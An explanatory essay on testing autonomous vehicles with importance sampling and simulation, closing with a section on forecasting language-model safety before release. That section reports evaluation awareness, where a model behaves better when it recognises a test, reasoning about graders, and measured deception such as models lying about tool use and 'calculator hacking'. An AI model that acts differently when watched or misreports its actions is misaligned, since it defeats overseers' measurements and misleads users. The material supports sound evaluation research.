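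Importance sampling also requires that every situation in which the car could fail has some chance of appearing in the tests. DNV and Feng et al. both recommend mixing ordinary situations with the dangerous ones, partly in case the tester has misjudged which situations are dangerous. If half the tests follow the natural frequencies, q is at least half of p for every situation, so no weight can exceed 2. This limits how much a single unexpected crash can distort the estimate.

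In a longer drive, the weight is the product of the ratios for every altered decision. Suppose a vehicle makes a lane change that has a natural probability of 1/1,000 and a test probability of 1/10, so the ratio is 1/100. If it then brakes hard, which has a natural probability of 1/100 and a test probability of 1/2, the second ratio is 1/50 and the weight of the drive is 1/5,000. Altering every vehicle's decisions at every moment would mean multiplying thousands of such ratios. A few drives could then have almost all the weight, making the estimate unreliable. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) had already applied importance sampling to automated vehicles, but the early methods worked only for a few vehicles over a few seconds.

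### The Michigan assessment

In 2021 Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan extended the method to whole drives by altering only one vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments. They scored each possible manoeuvre by multiplying its natural probability by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash. A manoeuvre with a probability of 1 percent and a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a crash scores 0.00001. One that is 100 times rarer but causes a crash half the time scores 0.00005, so the simulator would favour it. The researchers altered less than 2 percent of the manoeuvres near the car. This cut the number of 400-metre test drives they needed from 44 million to 87,000 for one simulated car, and from 141 million to 23,000 for another.

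In 2023 the group replaced hand-written rules with a neural network that learned when a vehicle should make a dangerous move. Mcity, the university's test facility, explains that the training method removes the long stretches in which other road users behave as expected. In one experiment the number of tests fell from 190 million to 91,000. The simulated car crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 of these hostile tests but in only 1.6 of every 10 million natural ones. Without weighting the test results to correct for this difference, the testers would have overstated the car's crash rate by a factor of about 20,000.

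In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* a full, two-part assessment that outsiders could carry out without access to a car's software. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test and checks a list of skills. The Driving Intelligence Test uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate over whole trips.

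For the competency test, the researchers first measure how each situation varies in recorded traffic. They found 11,701 cut-ins in one dataset and graded possible cut-ins by how hard the car would have to brake. They left out cases that needed almost no reaction and cases in which no car could avoid a collision, then chose 36 of the rest, taking more of them from the dangerous cases. The car attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

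Liu and colleagues attach 95 percent confidence to a pass, but this differs from the 95 percent in the previous section because it depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case would also pass similar ones. For cut-ins, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. If the 36 cases had been drawn at random, passing all of them would support only the claim that the car fails in fewer than about 8 percent of such cut-ins.

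*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to Autoware.Universe, a free driving program that researchers use widely. The tests covered city driving by day in dry weather at up to 30 miles per hour. The researchers gave the program the true positions of surrounding objects, so the results don't include any errors it would make in recognising them.

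Autoware passed 6 of 14 skills, including following another car and obeying traffic lights, and failed the other 8.

| Failed skill | Cases | Attempts that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle strays into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another vehicle turns left | 99 | 56% |
| Another vehicle enters the roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Autoware turns right | 37 | 32% |
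| Autoware enters a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another vehicle turns right | 72 | 3% |
| Autoware turns left across traffic | 91 | 3% |

These percentages do not predict how often Autoware would crash in traffic, because the researchers tested dangerous cases more often than they occur. The 14 skills also involve only the types of crash that made up 63.3 percent of reported crashes in the surrounding county in 2021, so even a perfect score would not show how Autoware handles the rest.

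For the driving intelligence test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity's streets, with traffic lights and roundabouts. After weighting, its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles. The laps also revealed a previously unreported fault. If another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware replanned its path and then stopped permanently. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. The test also found that Autoware predicts cross traffic will drive through red lights, which the program's manual already documented.

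This result is an easy test of importance sampling, because a car that crashes every 332 miles would crash about 30 times in 10,000 miles of ordinary simulation, enough for a reasonable estimate. The method saves far more testing for cars that rarely crash. The 2021 experiments are better evidence of this saving, because one of the simulated cars was about as safe as a human driver on motorways and the other was about three times safer.

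The researchers also ran both tests on Mcity's physical track. A Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 faced a dummy car turning left and a dummy child crossing the road, each on a low robotic platform. The Tesla avoided a collision in all ten cases. Autoware had failed both skills in simulation, but ten passes are too few to draw a conclusion about the Tesla. If the cases were random draws, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent.

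For the driving intelligence test, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove around the empty track while a computer added simulated traffic. The car's physics were real, but the researchers again supplied the positions of other vehicles. As in the simulation, they saw several kinds of crash, including one in which a simulated vehicle ran a red light and the Lincoln braked too late. The paper gives no crash rate for these laps. In 2023, Feng and colleagues estimated the crash rate of an earlier Autoware car on the same track using 117 tests. They calculated that the estimate would otherwise take 21 million tests.

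### Hazards missing from the traffic model

The Michigan papers describe their estimates as unbiased, which Feng and colleagues define to mean that the weighted tests give the same result on average as testing in their simulation of natural traffic. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how closely that simulation matches real traffic. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) makes this dependence explicit by defining the failure probability relative to a given distribution of traffic behaviour.

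If the model has only the frequency of a hazard wrong, the tester can recalculate the weights, as with night rain. But if the model leaves out a hazard, as the earlier tests left out snow, no weight can correct for it. Suppose loose cargo lies in the road in one of every 100,000 encounters, and the car hits it 10 percent of the time. This causes 10 crashes per 10 million encounters, but the estimate in the cut-in example would still be 3.

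The Michigan models leave out known hazards. The traffic data for the 2021 study came only from dry motorways in daylight. The 2023 study says it mainly covers two of the six layers in a scheme for classifying driving conditions, the shape of the road and the movement of vehicles. The other layers include weather and temporary changes to the road. Waymo's trouble with closed construction zones falls under temporary changes, so a crash rate from this kind of simulation would not have included it.

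DNV accepts that any such guarantee is conditional but argues that it is still useful if its assumptions are explicit, because others can then challenge them. One way to challenge a traffic model is to compare its crashes with real ones. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types is also close to the mix in Ann Arbor, where Mcity is.

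This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers adjusted the simulation to produce it. Part I of the assessment explains that simulated drivers make errors such as briefly overlooking a nearby vehicle. The researchers repeatedly ran the simulation, compared the frequency of each type of crash with real statistics, and changed the probabilities of these errors until the simulated and real frequencies were close. A comparison with crashes in a city whose records they had not used would be more convincing. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its generated crashes match the real proportions of 16 crash types well, but the generator took those proportions as input.

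Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, looked for a traffic model that would give realistic crash rates without such adjustment. They point out that few simulators can do this from ordinary driving data, and they attribute this to many driver models using a normal distribution for unusual behaviour. In recordings from the United States, Europe and China, accelerations more than five standard deviations from the prediction were on average about 70,000 times as common as a normal distribution implied.

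Their alternative gives the probability of a deviation larger than s as

(1 + s/a)^(1/k)

where a and k (a negative number) are fitted to the data. With the values they found for Waymo's cars, a deviation of ten standard deviations is about 7 times rarer than one of five. Under a normal distribution it would be tens of quadrillions of times rarer. Chen and colleagues report that simulations with the new formula produced crash rates consistent with real statistics and needed no later correction. This matters for importance sampling because the natural probability of an extreme manoeuvre is the numerator of its weight. If that probability is 70,000 times too low, so is the contribution of every crash that the manoeuvre causes.

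A traffic model can match human crash records perfectly and still be incomplete, because those records mostly contain hazards that people handle badly. A driver who sees a fire hose lying across the road usually stops, so the hose rarely appears in crash records, but a driverless car might drive over it. Importance sampling can make such a hazard appear more often in tests only after developers have found it some other way and added it to the traffic model.

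## How far a simulated test predicts a physical one

Even after a developer adds the fire hose to the traffic model, a real car may not react to it as the simulated car does. The simulated hose may be easier to see, or the simulated car may stop in a shorter distance. Differences like these make up the reality gap. Much of the evidence for a release comes from simulation, and that evidence is less reliable when the gap is larger.

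### Where simulation and reality differ

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide the gap among six parts of a test. The table gives an invented example for each.

| Part of the test | Difference between simulation and reality | Possible effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | The simulated road is level, but the real one slopes downhill | The real car takes longer to stop |
| Other road users | Simulated pedestrians never hesitate | The planner never has to deal with one who does |
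| Sensors | Real lidar receives fewer reflections from a dark coat | The real car detects the pedestrian later |
| Localisation (the car's estimate of its own position) | The simulator supplies the exact position, but satellite positioning is half a metre off | The real car passes closer to a cyclist |
| Vehicle motion | Simulated tyres grip better | The simulated car stops too soon |
| Computing hardware | A data-centre machine calculates faster than the onboard computer | The real car brakes later |

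A single test can be real in some of these parts and simulated in others, as a hardware-in-the-loop test is.

### False confidence and false alarms

Simulated and physical tests can disagree in two ways. A car may pass in simulation but fail physically, which gives false confidence and can put a dangerous car on the road. It may also fail in simulation but pass physically, which is a false alarm. Engineers then waste time looking for a fault in the car when the fault is in the simulator. A team that has investigated several false alarms may also start to dismiss simulated failures that are real.

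Developers can reduce false confidence by making the simulated test stricter, for example by requiring the car to stay 3 metres from a pedestrian instead of 2. This produces more false alarms, so Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to report how often each type of error occurs.

A simulator can look realistic and still wrongly predict the result of a physical test. If the onboard computer orders braking a tenth of a second later than the simulated one, a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres further before stopping. A car that stopped 1 metre short of a pedestrian in simulation will then hit her in reality, however realistic the simulated images were. If the simulated car had stopped 5 metres short, the real car would still stop in time. A crudely drawn pedestrian does not make the prediction less accurate if the car detects her at the same distance as a real one. People also cannot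 judge by eye how a network will respond, because synthetic and real images that look alike can produce different responses inside it.

### Measuring the gap with paired runs

To measure the gap, engineers run the same test once in simulation and once physically, with the same software and conditions as similar as possible. They can then compare these paired runs at three levels:

- **Sensor output:** whether the camera images and lidar points match, or whether a detector finds the same objects in both.
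- **System behaviour:** whether the car steers, brakes and follows the same path.
- **Safety outcome:** whether the car collides, or passes the test, in both.

A simulated test can match a physical one on one measure and differ on another. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared a small-scale car on an 11-metre indoor track with a simulated copy of both. The researchers matched the camera's position, field of view and frame rate, and three driving networks completed 50 ordinary laps in each setting. The steering angles did not differ statistically significantly between the two settings, but the cars' positions on the track did. Similar steering commands can produce different paths if a real car's wheels and motor respond differently from simulated ones.

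The researchers then disturbed the camera images with effects such as blur, noise and fog, for 285 laps in each setting. The cars failed at similar rates overall, leaving the track in 197 simulated laps (69 percent) and 206 physical ones (72 percent). But the simulated car recovered after 45 failures and the real car after only 15. The failure rates also differed for particular disturbances. With changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation, the cars failed in 27 of 45 simulated laps and 38 of 45 physical ones. When the researchers added a pattern designed to push the steering to one side, one network failed in 8 of 12 simulated laps and in none of the physical ones.

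Simulated and physical tests can therefore have similar failure rates even when they disagree in many cases, so engineers need to compare each simulated test with its physical counterpart. Some of the disagreement in this experiment may have come from the networks, because the researchers trained one copy of each on simulated images and another on real ones. The experiment also used a toy-sized car at 5 km/h, so it provides little evidence of how closely a simulator would match a full-size car.

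### Simulated failures on a real car

Fremont and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated simulated tests with a Lincoln MKZ on a closed track in California. The car ran Apollo, Baidu's free driving program. In each test it turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she hesitated. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the pedestrian and the car came within 2.5 metres of each other.

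About 2 percent of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The researchers repeated two of the unsafe tests and five safe ones several times each on the track, using a pedestrian dummy. Three of the safe tests were close to the failures.

| Simulated result | Unsafe track runs | Safe track runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 tests) | 5 | 3 |
| Safe (5 tests) | 1 | 14 |

The simulated failures recurred in 5 of 8 track runs, one of which ended in a collision. This rate is very uncertain because it comes from only two tests in one kind of situation. Each test produced both safe and unsafe runs on the track, so the three safe runs do not prove that either simulated failure was a false alarm. A developer who had run each test only once on the track might have seen no failures.

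Only one physical run was unsafe in a test that the simulation had classed as safe, and it was a near miss. The simulator predicted a minimum distance of 5.85 metres, but the car came within 1.94 metres. Two repeats gave distances of 5.73 and 6.36 metres, close to the prediction. The simulation was about right for a typical run but did not predict the occasional dangerous one, which matters more for safety.

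The same verdict can also have different causes. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another unsafe run of the same test, it detected the dummy but alternated between giving way and going first. An engineer who knew only that both runs were unsafe might have fixed one fault and left the other.

Fremont and colleagues measured how far the simulated car's behaviour differed from the real car's by putting the conditions recorded in four track runs back into the simulator and repeating each simulation five times. They compared the paths with a measure that counts a difference of one metre or one second as 1. At their furthest apart, the simulated and real paths differed by between 5 and 11 on this measure. The five simulations of each run used the same conditions but still differed from one another by between 1 and 4, because of variation in the driving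 software or its connection to the simulator. The researchers concluded that their simulator was good enough to find failures worth testing but too inaccurate to guarantee anything about the real car.

Eight people needed half a day to set up the physical test scenario and another half-day for about 25 runs. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, propose a check that takes less work, for failures that may come from faulty synthetic images. They search real recordings for situations that match the simulated one and see whether the failure also occurs there. This works only if somebody has recorded such a situation, and the people and vehicles in a recording cannot react to the car being tested.

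Developers can also run the same test in several simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. Such disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence, because two simulators that use the same overly optimistic model of tyre grip will both predict a stopping distance that is too short.

### What researchers measure and neglect

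Lambertenghi and colleagues chose their 235 studies from 4,195 publications. Of these studies, 179 tried to reduce the gap between simulated and physical tests, and the other 56 only measured it. The studies compared sensor data far more often than safety outcomes.

| What the studies compared | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or object detection | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or path | 96 |
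| Vehicle motion, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcome, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies used two or more of these kinds of measurement, and three used all four. A study that compares only images cannot show whether better images lead to more accurate verdicts. Even a study with several measurements may not relate them to each other, and the reviewers could not tell from their data how many studies did. Just eight studies reported how often the system passed, or how often a person or safety system had to take over.

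Few studies looked at localisation or computing hardware. Seven worked on position estimates, but none treated localisation as a main aspect of the gap. Two studies modelled computing delays. Four in five studies released no code, data or other material that outsiders could use to check the results. Of the 103 studies that tried to reduce the gap without measuring it, 15 did not substantively evaluate whether they had succeeded.

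The review covers peer-reviewed work published in English since 2018, so it leaves out comparisons that carmakers keep private. Those may be better than the published ones, but nobody outside the companies can rely on them. The reviewers recommend a public collection of tests run both in simulation and physically. It would report all four combinations of passing and failing, and separate routine tests from those close to the pass mark.

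### Making a simulator more realistic

The simplest way to reduce the gap between simulated and physical results is to calibrate the simulator on recorded data. For example, engineers measure how a car slows down on a wet road, then adjust the simulated tyres until the simulated car slows down the same way. Everything in the test is still simulated, and the calibration is limited by the range of conditions measured.

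Engineers can also build a simulated copy of a real place. For the California tests, a team made one from lidar scans and tens of thousands of photographs, reproducing even cracks in the road surface. The car's motion still came from a model, however, and the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not correctly model driving slightly uphill.

A learned world model is a network trained on recordings to generate what the sensors would receive next, like the generative part of Waymo's simulator. It may reproduce recorded drives very well, but in a closed-loop test it must also work when the car leaves the recorded path. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest checking views from new positions, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors, all on data not used for training. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy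 Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) points out that world models still generate things that could not happen and often get physical motion wrong.

The most common approach, used in 56 of the 179 studies, was to put real equipment into the simulation. Vehicle-in-the-loop tests, in which a real car reacts to virtual traffic, vary widely in what they simulate. Sim-on-Wheels adds virtual road users to the real car's sensor data. AD-VILS uses the car's real steering, brakes, positioning and computer but simulates its sensor inputs, so it can't show whether rain blinds the lidar.

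Each method improves only some parts of the test. A better lidar model, for example, does not correct for simulated pedestrians who never hesitate. Developers therefore also need a way to account for the remaining gap between simulated and physical tests.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few physical ones

Suppose a car fails in 1 percent of 100,000 simulated runs. The developer chooses 200 of them at random and repeats them with the real car, which gives these invented results:

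| | Real car fails | Real car passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 2 | 0 |
| Passes in simulation | 4 | 194 |

The real car failed 6 times and the simulated one twice, so the simulator missed failures in 4 of 200 runs, or 2 percent. The developer adds this difference to the simulated rate:

corrected rate = simulated rate + average difference in the paired runs
= 1% + (6 − 2)/200 = 3%

The precision of this estimate depends almost entirely on the paired runs. Their average difference of 0.02 has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of √((0.02 − 0.02²)/200), or about 0.01. Doubling this gives the usual 95 percent margin, about 2 percentage points. The margin on the simulated rate is only 0.06 points, so running a million simulations instead of 100,000 would barely narrow the overall margin. Halving it would take 800 paired runs instead of 200.

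With only four disagreements, the true margin of error extends further above the estimate than below it. An exact calculation that assumes no false alarms gives a range of about 1.5 to 6 percent, so the real failure rate could be twice the estimate.

The simulations still make the estimate more precise. The 200 physical runs alone would also give a failure rate of 3 percent, but with a margin of about 2.4 points, and the developer would need roughly 300 physical runs to match the corrected estimate's precision. This gain in precision depends on the car failing in the same runs in both settings. If the two simulated failures had occurred in runs that the real car passed, the estimate would still be 3 percent, but the margin would grow to about 2.8 points, wider than without the simulator.

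Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid this problem by giving the simulated results a weight that depends on how well they predict the physical ones. If ρ is the correlation between the two, and there are n paired runs and k further simulated ones, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × variance of one physical result

With many simulated runs, k/(k + n) is close to 1, so a correlation of 0.9 removes about 81 percent of the variance, and the example's correlation of 0.57 removes about a third.

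Luo and colleagues, who work mainly at the chipmaker NVIDIA, estimated the average closest distance a car comes to another vehicle at intersections. Their estimate from 138 real drives, each paired with a simulation, and 781 more simulated drives was as precise as one from 807 real drives. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, but the conditions were favourable, because the company's simulator reconstructed the recorded drives and used the same driving software. For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors in walking speed was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations did not reduce the number of real tests needed. The researchers then used 50 of the 200 paired tests to train a program that predicts the real error from the simulated one. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but they could not use those 50 tests again in the estimate, so its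 variance fell by only about 6 percent.

Badithela and colleagues used the unweighted correction for a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. With 60 paired tests and 700 further simulations, the correction reduced the number of physical tests needed by just over a quarter. They then tested a second control program from four starting positions, one of which was harder than the others. The correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.59, and the correction saved about a fifth of the physical tests. When the researchers left out the hard position, the correlation dropped to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulations reflected the difficulty of the hard position but could not predict which tests from the easier positions would fail. Similarly, a driving simulator could have a high correlation with road tests because it reflects that night rain is harder than daylight,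 without predicting which daylight encounters are dangerous.

The correction also requires the paired runs to be a random sample of the simulated runs. Fremont and colleagues chose their paired runs by hand, so those runs can't be used to correct the 2 percent failure rate in their simulations. Even Badithela and colleagues met this condition only approximately, because most of their simulated objects came from an online library and had no physical counterpart.

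A small set of paired runs cannot rule out rare failures that the simulator misses. Suppose the simulator predicts one failure in a million runs, and 200 paired runs all agree. By the 3/n rule, the simulator could still be missing failures in up to 1.5 percent of runs. To show with 95 percent confidence that it misses failures in fewer than one in a million runs, the developer would need about 3 million paired runs without a missed failure. Simulation was supposed to make testing on that scale unnecessary. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs, but only for dangers already identified. Luo and colleagues say that their method covers average performance and that developers must assess rare failures separately. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) also attempts a formal argument from simulated results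 to real ones, and calls it a first step.

### Guidance on credibility and the limits of extrapolation

Every simulator has a reality gap, so regulators ask developers to justify using simulation. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts negotiations on international vehicle rules, has issued guidelines on testing automated driving. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, these recommend that developers compare virtual tests with physical ones and justify any conclusion about conditions those comparisons did not cover. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, also combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests. Its procedure allows the simulated car to have perfect perception in some tests, so a good result in those tests does not show that the real car would detect a pedestrian.

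Developers still have to decide how much disagreement between simulated and physical results to accept. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for measurable limits tied to particular claims. A simulator that gets stopping distances wrong by half a metre may be adequate for comparing two versions of a planner, since the error affects both, but it is inadequate for approving a car that stops 30 centimetres short of a pedestrian in simulation, because the real car could hit the pedestrian.

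A small error can also grow outside the tested range. Stopping distance under full braking is v²/(2μg), where v is speed, μ is tyre grip and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. Suppose the simulator sets μ at 0.8 but the real value is 0.7. At 30 km/h the simulated car stops in 4.4 metres and the real one in 5.1, a difference that engineers might mistake for measurement error. At 90 km/h the distances are about 40 and 45.5 metres, so the real car travels more than a car's length further. Paired runs at 30 km/h would therefore not justify relying on the simulator at 90. Engineers could use the formula to predict how this error grows, but there is no such formula for how a detector's errors change between clear weather and fog.

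Paired comparisons may stop applying when the car or the simulator changes. Repeating every paired run after each update would be very expensive, and Lambertenghi and colleagues want research into which results developers can safely keep. If engineers replace only the lidar, for example, they can probably keep their measurements of how the car slows once it brakes, but they would have to repeat the comparisons of how far away the car detects a pedestrian.

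## Predicting how a language model will behave after release

Developers of language models also need to know how well test results predict behaviour in use. In one respect this is easier for them than for carmakers, because they can give a new chatbot the exact words that users typed to the old one, while no simulator reproduces exactly what a car's sensors would receive. OpenAI uses saved conversations this way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Many other safety tests use prompts that testers wrote or selected because models handle them badly, so the failure rate on those prompts does not predict how often the model will fail in use.

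### Why adversarial prompts do not give failure rates

OpenAI's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include results on "Challenging Prompts", a collection of real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compare these results with the rates that OpenAI later measured in ChatGPT. The table gives some of their figures for GPT-5.4.

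| Type of content | Unsafe replies to Challenging Prompts | Unsafe replies in use, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

The failure rate on the test is about 1,200 times the rate in use for violence and about 60 times for sexual content, so a developer cannot convert one rate into the other by dividing by a fixed number. The order also differs, since GPT-5.4 did worse on the violence prompts than on the sexual ones but in use produced unsafe sexual content eight times as often as unsafe violent content. As with the searches for driving failures, the test percentage depends on which prompts the testers chose to include.

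Developers still need adversarial prompts to test rare, severe cases, such as a request for help with a weapon, because a random sample of conversations may not contain them.

### Evaluation awareness

Drawing prompts at random from real use would solve the selection problem. But the measured rate can still be wrong if the model detects that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently as a result.

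Suppose, with invented figures, that a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 2 percent of tasks that it treats as real and in 0.2 percent of those that it recognises as tests. It recognises 90 percent of the tests, and it mistakes 5 percent of real tasks for tests. The tester measures a rate of

0.90 × 0.2% + 0.10 × 2% = 0.38%

but in use the rate is

0.05 × 0.2% + 0.95 × 2% = 1.91%

or five times as high. Running more tests would only measure the 0.38 percent more precisely.

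Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. They gave a separate copy of the model complete records of GPT-5.2's work and asked whether each came from a test. They searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it replies, for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Finally, they searched for "metagaming", any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might reward.

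| Source of the task | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (passing by a shortcut) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench programming tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
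| AIME mathematics questions | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The model identified nearly every test, often from obvious signs such as exam-style wording. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly with users who were trying out its abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. However, a model that can identify a test when asked does not necessarily think about being tested while working. GPT-5.2 could identify almost all the AIME questions as tests but reasoned about oversight in only 1.46 percent of them. A model might also recognise a test without writing this down, in which case a search of its reasoning would miss it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

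Awareness of being tested does not always make a model behave better. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reason about oversight respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what the model infers the test is measuring. It might, for example, treat a warning as an obstacle in a puzzle. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they did not accurately predict rates of misbehavior.

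Developers have tried to make tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a tool that audits models in invented conversations, includes changes meant to make its scenarios more realistic. But OpenAI warns that an environment one generation of models accepts as real may look artificial to the next.

### How deployment simulation works

A developer can avoid most of the signs of a test by using real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which it published in June, describes a method with five steps:

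1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before. The developer adds any it finds to the list of behaviours to track.
4. The developer fixes the instructions for the graders, language models that label each reply, and uses them to count how often each behaviour occurs. This rate is the forecast.
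5. After release, the developer applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

If 25 of 100,000 regenerated replies contain hateful content, for instance, the developer forecasts 25 such replies per 100,000 in use.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI first removed information that could identify users. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes business accounts, temporary chats, outside software that calls the models directly and conversations with attached files. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours, 11 involving disallowed or harmful content and 9 involving misalignment, such as lying about tool use.

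The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore could not have influenced the April forecasts, but those forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers did the whole exercise retrospectively.

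### How accurate the forecasts were

The forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the three releases. For a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, that means a forecast of about 15 or 7.

The researchers also checked whether the simulation predicted the direction of large changes (a factor of at least 1.5). For disallowed content, it was right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the Challenging Prompts. Part of this difference comes from the extremism category, where the Challenging Prompts had produced no unsafe replies from any of the models. They therefore could not show a change, and the researchers counted all three cases as wrong predictions. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10, which is weak evidence of a difference.

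Overall, the simulation did no better than the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Those 11 included 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. OpenAI emphasises the large changes, which matter most for a release decision. But a developer does not know before release which rates will change a lot, so it cannot rely on the simulation only for those.

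| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often was nearly exact, and assuming no change would have missed the increase. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been too low by a factor of only about 3.

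The only evidence that the audit can find new behaviour comes from calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later simulated that release and found that the audit would have revealed the behaviour beforehand. They know of no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. But calculator hacking was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1, so the result does not show that the audit would find a rare one.

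### Changed inputs and an unfaithful environment

A forecast can be wrong because users write different things to the new model, or because the simulation differs from the real service. These correspond to distribution shift and the reality gap in the earlier sections. To separate them, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use, after its release. This gave them two comparisons:

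- Input error compares GPT-5.4's simulated behaviour on the old conversations with its simulated behaviour on the new ones. The model and the simulation are the same, so any difference comes from the conversations.
- Environment error compares GPT-5.4's simulated behaviour on the new conversations with its behaviour in real use. The model and the kind of conversation are the same, so any difference comes from the simulation.

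Suppose a behaviour occurs 8 times per 100,000 replies in the simulation on old conversations, 10 times in the simulation on new ones and 40 times in real use. The input error is 8/10 and the environment error is 10/40. Their product, 8/40, is the full error, so the forecast is a fifth of the actual rate. The two errors can also cancel. With rates of 20, 10 and 20, the forecast would be exactly right even though each error is a factor of 2.

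The environment caused most of the largest errors for GPT-5.4. A perfectly faithful environment would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT users, and they have since corrected this. This is fairly good news because engineers can correct their own software more easily than they can predict what users will write. But the estimate of input error comes from a single release, and a larger change to the product could change users' messages much more.

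The period from which conversations are sampled also matters. For many behaviours, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next. Users may not be the only cause, because OpenAI also changes a model's standing instructions while it is in use. The researchers had sampled from a long period but concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

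### What replayed conversations leave out

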